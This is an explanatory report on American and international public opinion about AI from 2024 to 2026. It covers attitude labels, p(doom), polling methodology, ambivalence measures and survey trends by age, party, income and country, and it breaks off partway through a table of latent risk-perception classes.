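# Public and professional attitudes to AI, 2024 to 2026: enthusiasts, sceptics and doomers

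## What do "enthusiast", "sceptic" and "doomer" mean, and how are attitudes measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of opinion polls after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Between 2024 and 2026 people used AI more and, in the United States especially, liked it less. Commentators also began sorting one another into camps. An *enthusiast* thinks AI is capable, or soon will be, and expects its effects to be mainly good. A *sceptic* doubts that AI works as well as its makers claim, or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A *doomer* thinks powerful AI could well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the word is often an insult.

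"Enthusiast", "sceptic" and "doomer" describe positions in an argument, and the public, or any profession, may not divide along the same lines. A nurse who likes her note-taking software but dreads what AI will do to her children's job prospects fits none of these labels. If a poll made people with the same mixed views pick a side, the results could still show an even split. How much of the divide is between people, and how much is within each person, depends partly on what the labels mean and partly on how pollsters word their questions.

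### Valence, effectiveness and trajectory

In *VET* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, separates three things that the everyday labels combine. She was writing with American news and social media in mind, and she warns that attitudes in China and parts of the Global South are quite different.

*Valence* is how good or bad a speaker takes AI to be. Morris includes the effects a speaker expects, from lost jobs to faster medical discovery, feelings about whatever AI has come to stand for, such as capitalism or the technology industry, and the motives that some people ascribe to the machines. *Effectiveness* is how capable and reliable a speaker takes AI to be. This depends partly on the comparison, since a diagnostic system that makes mistakes may still make fewer than doctors do. *Trajectory* is how fast a speaker expects AI's progress, adoption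 and effects to be. These speeds can differ. For example, AI may identify a promising drug quickly while patient trials and regulatory approval take as long as before.

Out of these dimensions Morris builds four narratives. The last column has an invented speaker for each.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | very good | high | fast | "Within five years AI will outthink every doctor alive, and cancer will be history." |
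| Doom | very bad | high | fast | "Within five years AI will outthink every doctor alive, and nobody will be able to switch it off." |
| Denial | very bad | low | slow | "It makes things up, it always will, and hospitals are sacking people to pay for it." |
| Normalcy | neutral to good | moderate | slow | "It's handy, like the PC was, and hospitals will need thirty years to get much out of it." |

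The Hype and Doom speakers both expect AI to surpass human ability soon, but they disagree about what happens next. Someone can therefore move from one camp to the other without changing their mind about what AI will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known doomer, did roughly that. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him around 1998 calling for humanity to reach the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, "as fast as possible". He now wants AI development to stop, and is co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* oddly describes him as a "well-known AI skeptic", although he fears AI because he expects it to surpass human ability.

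"Sceptic" is the most ambiguous of the words, since people use it for two largely unrelated doubts, one about whether AI works and the other about whether it is worth having. A programmer who has spent hours fixing an AI assistant's bugs may doubt that it works well but have no objection to the idea of it. An illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator knows that it works well enough to take away her living, and she doesn't think it is worth that. Morris's Denial narrative combines the two doubts, so it fits the programmer only partly and the illustrator hardly at all. Morris's coordinates might even place the illustrator near the doomers, though she has never thought about extinction. The four narratives describe the loud positions in American media fairly well, but some people don't fit neatly into any of them.

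People within Denial have different doubts. Morris cites the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that no computational system can understand as a person does. She also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thinks that the current technical approach will fail and that systems with explicit knowledge and logical rules would be more fruitful. His objection leaves room for a capable AI built another way. Morris notes that Denial arguments seem to conflict, since the same people call AI ineffective and fear that society will adopt it too quickly. Her own distinction between technical progress and adoption resolves most of this conflict, because managers can rush to buy a tool that turns out not to work.

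Normalcy is the reason to keep effectiveness and trajectory separate. Morris's map is a two-by-two grid with valence on one axis and effectiveness and trajectory merged on the other, because most people who think AI is powerful also think it is moving fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are an exception. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" grants that AI has made real progress and compares it with electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to spread and to raise productivity. The merged axis places them near people who think AI is useless. Separate axes show that they hold a middling view of what AI can do and expect it to take a long time to change much.

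### Labels that opponents give

"Denier", "doomer" and "hype" are all pejorative terms. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, says that people opposed to considering the risks came up with "doomer" as a derogatory term. King also complains that it lumps varied people into a single group, which critics can dismiss as soon as one member argues badly.

Morris also judges the narratives, and says the work represents her own opinion. She thinks Hype exaggerates how fast people will adopt AI, and points to self-driving cars, which spread much more slowly than their makers predicted. She thinks Doom may lead the public to overrate extremely unlikely events. Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the danger she puts at nearly 100%, would dispute that they are extremely unlikely. She answers Denial with coding tools, drug discovery and new solutions to old problems in mathematics. These are strong evidence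 against the claim that AI does nothing useful, but have no bearing on whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. She answers Normalcy with the recent jump in AI's ability to find security flaws in software. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the jump and reply that their claim is about how long institutions take to absorb such abilities.

Justen uses the word "tribe" for a camp that is also a social group, with its own conferences, funders and forums. He describes an AI safety tribe, whose members worry about catastrophe, and a left-leaning coalition that grew out of research on bias in AI, which he names "Bluesky AI" after the social network. On the other side he puts effective accelerationism, a movement for faster and less regulated progress, and the "Tech Right" that absorbed it. By his account, "AI as normal technology" never became a tribe because nobody spends millions building a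 community around it. His impression is that people who fear AI may end the world tend to like technology, and that the Bluesky critics despise AI products more than those people do. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. If he is right, a typical member of the safety tribe would seem more favourable to AI than a Bluesky critic when asked about liking AI tools, but less favourable when asked about fearing AI's future.

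### Whom pollsters ask

For a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a known population, so that everyone in it has a known chance of selection. This lets them state a margin of error. With a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% should be within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20, provided that people who refuse to answer do not differ much from the rest. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, for instance by joining an online panel or clicking a link. It does not provide such a margin of error, however large it is. If 20,000 developers fill in a questionnaire on a website for developers, the sample still includes only developers who visit that site and chose to answer.

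Researchers often use quotas or weights to make an opt-in sample match the population on traits such as age and sex. This works to the extent that those traits account for people's opinions of AI. It does little to correct for an unmeasured liking for technology that panel members may share. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, looked at sampling in 112 studies from a database that covers 2014 to 2023. Only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% made some adjustment for representativeness, and 43% recruited people online and made none.

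An opt-in sample or interviews with twenty people can show that some people both value AI and fear it, but neither can show what share of a country or profession feels that way.

### What pollsters ask

Poll results can also depend on how the question is worded. Pollsters commonly ask a single question that weighs good against bad. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Others ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or whether it will be good for society. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared the answers to such questions, so a difference between two polls may come from the wording alone. They also show that ignoring the middle answer can mislead readers. In one British survey, 28% saw more risks than benefits, 14% saw more benefits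 than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. The first two figures alone would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group.

People who tick the middle answer, "equal", may be either ambivalent or indifferent. *Ambivalence* means seeing large benefits and large harms at once, while *indifference* means seeing little of either. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) illustrates ambivalence with Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it. Marking his attitude as "neutral" on a scale from negative to positive would hide both feelings.

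The remedy is to collect separate ratings of the good and the bad. Call them P and N. The psychologist Kaplan proposed in 1972 to measure ambivalence as the total feeling minus the lean to one side:

(P + N) − |P − N|

This always comes to twice the smaller rating. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed in 1995 to take the average strength of feeling instead of the total:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Three invented people, rating AI's benefits and harms from 0 to 5, show what each formula picks up.

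| | P | N | Net (P − N) | Kaplan | Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ambivalent | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Enthusiast with a small worry | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

The indifferent and the ambivalent person get the same net score. Kaplan's formula separates them but gives the enthusiast the same score as the indifferent person, while the later formula separates all three. Neither formula measures whether people feel torn. Priester and Petty report that when Thompson and colleagues asked people directly, the answers correlated only moderately with the calculated scores, at 0.40 for Thompson's formula and 0.32 for Kaplan's. Someone may rate both benefits and harms at 5 and feel no conflict, perhaps because she expects the benefits to go to patients and the harms to clerks.

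Schepman and Rodway introduced the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) note that Schepman and Rodway found positive and negative attitudes can coexist in one person. Flanders and Nungsari also take up Koenig's warning against lumping together three questions under "acceptance": whether people will use AI themselves, whether they will hand decisions to it, and whether they think it desirable for society. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still be unwilling to hand decisions to AI and may not think it desirable for society.

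### Sorting people into groups

Some researchers identify camps from the answers themselves, using latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers hidden groups from patterns of response. People's answers to different questions are often related. For example, a person who expects AI to cure diseases is probably also more likely to welcome it at work. The method assumes that these relationships arise entirely because the respondents are a mixture of groups, or classes, so that within a class, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. It then estimates the size of each class and how likely its members are to give each answer. When all the answers are on numerical scales, the method is called latent profile analysis.

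Latent class analysis gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with a 10% chance of belonging to one class, 8% to another and 82% to the last. A chart that counts her only in the last class leaves out that uncertainty. Researchers also partly decide how many classes there are. They fit a model with one class, then two, then three, compare how well each fits, and choose among the better ones by judging which makes sense. The review calls this step "critical but subjective" and says there is no one true model. The method may return three or four groups even if opinion shades gradually from warm to cold.

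Flanders and Nungsari mention a 2024 study in which Shum and Lau found profiles of enthusiasts, sceptics and the indecisive. Shum and Lau built these profiles partly from questions about AI, so the profiles were bound to differ in their views of AI. Such groups are useful for describing how answers combine. A harder test of whether the camps are real is to group people by their wider values, leaving out their views on AI, and then see whether the camps still appear.

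### p(doom)

Surveys of extinction risk and debates among AI researchers often centre on *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The measure is less exact than it looks because, as King objects, people mean different things by it. Two people who state the same figure may disagree about nearly everything.

A p(doom) depends on the time span it covers and on whether it assumes that advanced AI is built. One reader of King's post suggested splitting the figure into the chance that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all tasks, and the chance of doom if they do. If AI doom requires AGI, a speaker who puts AGI this century at 10% and doom given AGI at 80% has a p(doom) of 8%, and so does a speaker who puts AGI this century at 80% and doom given AGI at 10%. The first doubts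 that AGI is coming and the second expects it to go well, so their views are closer to those of a sceptic and an enthusiast, respectively, than to each other.

"Doom" has no fixed definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of what it could have achieved. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(Doom)*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that under this definition someone can consistently estimate a 20% chance of doom and a more than 90% chance of existential catastrophe. Several readers replied that they take "existential" to mean only extinction.

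Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a training method important to chatbots, gave two different estimates in one podcast interview. He gave "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead, and about a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. TechRadar put the 50% in its headline. People may also have one estimate based on their own reasoning and another that takes into account the views of those who disagree with them, and they seldom say which they are giving. According to King, many people state a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group worried about AI, or just to start a conversation.

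## How did public opinion of AI change between 2024 and 2026?

Many more Americans used AI chatbots in 2026 than in 2024. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from its randomly recruited panel between February 17 and 23. Of these, 49% said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked whether they ever use them. The new wording probably hasn't exaggerated the rise, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but perhaps not in 2026.

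Only 16% of the people in that survey thought AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive, while 40% thought it would be negative. Another 31% expected equal amounts of each, and 13% weren't sure. Respondents were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative.

Polls that repeat the same questions from year to year don't show opinion of AI worsening steadily as use has grown.

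### Has opinion soured steadily?

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" barely changed between 2024 and 2026, according to all three Pew surveys from those years. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew Research Center (2026), which lists the results of all six surveys since 2021, shows that nearly all the increase came earlier. The share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, then reached 52% by August 2023. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, but the 2022 result was almost the same.

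The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from 3,270 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel, who answered between May 4 and 11 (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026).

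Because of this V shape, the change in Gallup's figures depends on the starting year. The share of the public with a negative view of AI rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, but this only returned it to its 2023 level. The figures therefore don't show that opinion has worsened year by year.

It is hard to say why Gallup's line dips while Pew's stays flat. Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge its effects. Some people may have decided by 2025 that AI was doing less damage than they had feared but still felt uneasy about it, though this is a guess. Both series show that adults as a whole were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023, while adults under 30 were much more negative than they had been.

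| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited: all adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew, more concerned than excited: under 30 | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Gallup, more harm than good: all adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup, more harm than good: under 30 | 30% | 36% | 47% |

The V-shaped trend in Gallup's results comes from older people. Among under-30s, the share who saw more harm than good in AI dipped only slightly, to 27% in 2024, and then climbed. If under-30s make up about a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen from a little over 40% in 2023 to about 30% in 2025, then risen to about 37%.

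The steepest recent change is in a Quinnipiac University poll with no middle answer. Interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers and ask whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on 1,397 adults interviewed from March 19 to 23, 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who had no view a year earlier, rather than from people who had expected more good.

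Roser, who runs the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026, all of them probability samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. A middle option mostly draws people away from the positive answer. Only 9% answered positively in both the Pew and Gallup surveys, where 37% and 52% respectively chose the middle option, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's survey.

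People increasingly doubted whether AI was worth having, but they didn't think it worked less well. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 how AI compares with people at various tasks. The share saying that it does worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, although respondents rated it below people at every task in both surveys. Quinnipiac found that trust in AI's information had barely changed in a year, with 21% trusting it most or almost all of the time. In Morris's terms, valence fell while effectiveness held steady or rose.

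### From spring to autumn 2026

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the closest view of change within 2026 because the center surveyed mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19; 1,241 people took part both times. It asked what they thought "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next ten years. The share expecting a negative impact was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference well within sampling error. The share expecting a positive impact was 17% and then 18%.

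Over the same four months, the share of people opposed to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The rise is far outside the margin of error and just as large among people who answered both times. People can evidently turn against local data centres without changing their opinion of AI. News stories that treat protests over data centres as a measure of feeling about AI in general confuse two attitudes that moved separately.

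Annenberg's figures also suggest that AI use has not grown steadily. Between the two waves, the share of respondents who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Students' summer holidays might explain some of this change, but non-use also rose among people over 65, from 25% to 34%.

Opinion had changed little by the autumn. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll with that title, released on September 30, found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good. The results were almost the same as in March, although the pollsters describe the new poll as following warnings about rogue AI agents. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported on October 8 in Scripps News'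 *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% thought so, close to the 63% who told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly.

From October 9 to 13, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. According to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. This is the most favourable split of the recent American polls, probably because almost everyone chose one answer or the other. Few of the 42% can have been very enthusiastic, since Roser reports that only 2% of the sample chose "extremely good", while 17% chose "extremely bad".

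### Why did young adults turn against AI?

In 2024 adults under 30 were the age group least worried about AI in the United States, but McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that this was no longer true by June 2026. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in August 2024 to 55% in June 2026. Their share was 20 points below that of people aged 65 and over in 2024, and four points below in 2026.

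Most of the 16-point rise in concern among under-30s must come from individuals changing their minds. New adults replaced about a sixth of the group between 2024 and 2026. That turnover could produce the whole rise only if almost none of the people who left the group were concerned and almost all of the newcomers were.

Commentators usually attribute the change in opinion to fear for jobs, and Pew's two trend questions allow a rough test of this. If they are right, the age groups that became most pessimistic about jobs should also have become most concerned about AI.

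| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Expect AI to mean fewer US jobs, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% to 55% (+16) | 61% to 73% (+12) |
| 30–49 | 47% to 51% (+4) | 66% to 74% (+8) |
| 50–64 | 56% to 47% (−9) | 69% to 72% (+3) |
| 65 and over | 59% to 59% (0) | 58% to 63% (+5) |

The pattern fits fairly well, although four age groups are very little evidence. Gallup's figures are consistent with this. The share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, which brought them closer to older adults but still below Gallup's figure of 79% for all adults. Pessimism about jobs could explain why young adults stopped being unusually relaxed about AI. It explains less well why they are now more negative than older people about its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect, compared with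 37% of people aged 50 and over.

The Quinnipiac poll is the exception, since 81% of its Generation Z respondents (born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 70% of all adults. Even in that poll, only 26% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make it obsolete. In Annenberg's first wave, 29% of under-30s worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in which only 3% had lost a job because of AI and 24% knew someone affected. These figures don't rule out fear for jobs as a cause, because students who expect to look for their first job in 2027 have no job to lose but may be the most frightened group.

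Schooling is a weaker candidate. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who think AI will do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in a year, but the share was similar across Generation Z (68%), Millennials (66%) and Generation X (67%). Annenberg did find a difference by age, with 51% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s expecting AI to have a negative impact on education and skills, but it asked the question only once, so the result can't show a change.

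Distrust of companies is the explanation that best fits the timing. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, trust fell only from 31% to 27%, so young people account for a good part of the fall. But distrust of companies and dislike of AI may both reflect the same general mood. Gallup's published percentages don't show whether the young people who lost trust in businesses are the same ones who came to think AI harmful, or which change came first.

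Concern about the environment may also have helped sour young people on AI, though this possibility gets less attention. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, the gap between young and old was widest on the environment, where 67% of under-30s expected AI to do harm, against 35% of over-65s. Household utility costs came next, at 53% and 25%, while the gap over jobs was 19 points. Annenberg has no earlier figures on the environment, so it is unknown whether young people's worry about it grew between 2024 and 2026. However, young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health, a subject with little connection to work (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

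### Party, income and sex

The parties also switched places while Pew's national figure stayed flat. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In 2025 the two parties were about level, at 50% and 51%, and by June 2026 Democrats were more likely to be concerned, at 56% to 49%. Since the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, Democrats must have grown considerably more worried while Republicans grew less so.

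Democrats and Republicans switched places most clearly on regulation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so this part of the change may have more to do with Donald Trump than with AI. Views of companies shifted in the same direction, but less. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to lack confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 65% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans. The overall share was 59% in both years.

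The gap between the parties looks wider when only people with strong views are counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points, while 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll of an opt-in panel in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country in June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans gave a negative answer.

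These differences are modest by the standards of American politics. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey question about whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Trump. AI regulation divided the parties less than any other area, though 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans still thought she would have done better. People seem to have few party positions on AI to repeat so far, and seem to answer partly according to whom they trust in office.

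Americans' views of AI differ more by income than by party. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 26% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 52% in households earning over $200,000. The latter was the only group in the published tables in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. More women (61%) than men (49%) expected more harm than good. Well-paid people are also much more likely to use AI in their jobs, and the section on workers discusses whether using AI makes people view it more favourably.

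### Outside the United States

Ipsos asks people in 32 countries the same questions every year, mostly through online panels, whose members in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than their compatriots. In the 2026 survey, an average of 51% said that products and services using AI make them excited and 50% said they make them nervous, with many saying both (Ipsos, 2026). More people were nervous than excited in North America (65% nervous, 29% excited) and Europe (50% nervous, 39% excited). The reverse was true in Latin America (47% nervous, 56% excited) and in Asia and the Pacific (52% nervous, 64% excited). People in Asia and the Pacific were slightly more nervous than Europeans but far more excited.

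Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of people in Ipsos's surveys who believed AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many countries between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China. In 2026 that share fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed the year before. In Britain, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, and the share excited by AI products fell by eight points in the last year, to 29%, according to Ipsos's *The British reserve* (2026). Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) nevertheless plays down these changes. It describes one sudden shift, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and little change since, a pattern also seen in Pew's American surveys.

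Concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries in a Pew survey of 37 countries, published in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, found in earlier Ipsos data that people in every country with income per head below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. It reports several possible explanations, which it says are hard to test. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to make up for missing skills, and the work that chatbots can do is more common in richer ones. Singapore is an exception, as it is both rich and optimistic, and trust in government might be part of the reason. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share in any country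 surveyed.

As of 2025, there was no obvious sign of a similar shift among young people outside the United States. In all 25 countries that Pew surveyed that year, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be more concerned than excited about AI. In Britain, 46% of the older group and 31% of the younger group were more concerned than excited, and in Greece the figures were 59% and 18%.

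## Do people fall into camps, or hold both views at once?

Polls usually report how many people fear AI and how many welcome it, but seldom how many do both. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19. It found that 61% agreed they felt anxious about the rise of AI, and 48% agreed they were excited about the possibilities it brings to their lives. Because these figures add up to 109%, at least 9% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, but the overlap could be as high as 48%. The published totals therefore don't show whether most respondents held only one of these views or many held both.

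| | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if the feelings are unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious and excited | 9% | 29% | 48% |
| Anxious only | 52% | 32% | 13% |
| Excited only | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% | 39% |

With the smallest overlap, nearly everyone belongs to one of two camps. With the largest, almost half the public has mixed feelings, and everyone who is excited is also anxious. The middle column assumes that anxious people are as likely to be excited as calm people. Anxiety presumably makes excitement less likely, so the true overlap is probably below 29%, but measuring it would require linking each person's answers.

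The totals also limit how many people can have had strong mixed feelings. In the same survey, 21% strongly agreed that they were anxious and 12% strongly agreed that they were excited, so at most 12% can have felt both strongly. If more than 24% agreed that they were both anxious and excited, most of them must have felt at least one of the two only mildly. If only 9% did, all of them could have felt both strongly.

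If the shares of people agreeing with two opposing statements add up to more than 100%, some people must agree with both. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", while 59% agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them agreed with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 21% expected both harmful and valuable unintended outcomes. These minimums may slightly overstate how many people actually hold both views, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them.

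Ipsos, which can compare each person's answers, reports that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI, and that this is becoming more common. Its published summary doesn't give the size of the overlap. On average across its 32 countries, 51% were excited and 50% nervous, so at least 1% must have been both. In Asia and the Pacific, where 64% were excited and 52% nervous, the minimum was 16%. In North America, 29% were excited and 65% nervous, so the two camps could be entirely separate.

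Some polls don't let people express mixed feelings about AI. For the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters had to choose one of four descriptions of AI: 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". The institute combines the first two and reports that 71% hold a negative view, but many of those voters may also find AI intriguing. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) compares AI to a political candidate who would be "losing in a landslide". This comparison also leaves out mixed feelings, because it treats a person's view of AI as a single choice, like a vote.

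### Studies that link each person's answers

Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared the results with a survey of the public. They asked how much risk and benefit people saw in AI, then used latent profile analysis to sort the respondents into profiles. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people fell into each profile.

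| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were much more favourable to AI than the public, but no more likely to take a side. The positive and sceptical profiles together made up 30% of each sample. Within that 30%, positive scientists outnumbered sceptical ones by about two to one, while sceptical members of the public outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one.

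Among the other 70%, scientists mostly saw AI as both very risky and very beneficial, whereas the public mostly fell into the "ambiguous" profile, presumably because they gave middling answers. People who know AI well may have stronger views about both its benefits and its risks. However, only about 8% of the scientists replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. That could also help explain why the indifferent profile contains only about five scientists.

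Opinion looks more like two opposing camps when researchers ask about the economy. Borwein, Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through the polling company YouGov in November 2023. Their preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, appeared in final form in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. The questions covered AI's effects on wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would complement or replace workers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, calls the four resulting groups Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains.

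Substituters expect AI to replace workers, lower wages and increase inequality. Complementers expect it to make workers more skilled and the economy richer. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) describes the Substituters as the larger group and the Complementers as "only slightly smaller". It is less clear whether the Skeptics have decided that AI is oversold or haven't made up their minds. Magistro describes them as highly doubtful of AI's promised impacts, but the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which announces a grant for her next project, describes them as people who "lack decisive views".

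Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI, while Complementers preferred retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the income lost when someone has to take a worse-paid job. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) explains that one group wants to stop or delay job losses, while the other accepts some losses and wants to help workers adapt. But Northeastern University reports that retraining was by far the most popular response to AI job losses in the team's survey of 6,000 people, with support across party lines, so many Substituters may want retraining as well as restrictions.

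The same kind of analysis shows a gap between politicians and the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* covers 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought AI would complement workers, while the constituents were more likely to think it would replace them. Differences in the make-up of the two groups didn't fully explain the gap. Politicians were more doubtful of AI's economic benefits in places that had already seen a lot of automation, so local experience may shape people's expectations.

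Two large groups of people can have opposite forecasts about AI without having opposite feelings about it. A translator might expect AI to push down her wages and still enjoy using it. Someone who thinks AI will help senior lawyers and replace junior ones also can't easily express that view in answer to a question about whether AI will complement or replace workers.

### Why the studies find different groups

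In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) studied whether people who worry about AI also worry about road safety. The three civil engineers applied latent class analysis to the answers of 5,255 Americans in a Pew survey from August 2024. They used questions about how concerned people were about six possible harms (biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs), whether they were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation went far enough. They chose a model with four classes.

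| Class | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about each harm; 46% distrust AI with important decisions |
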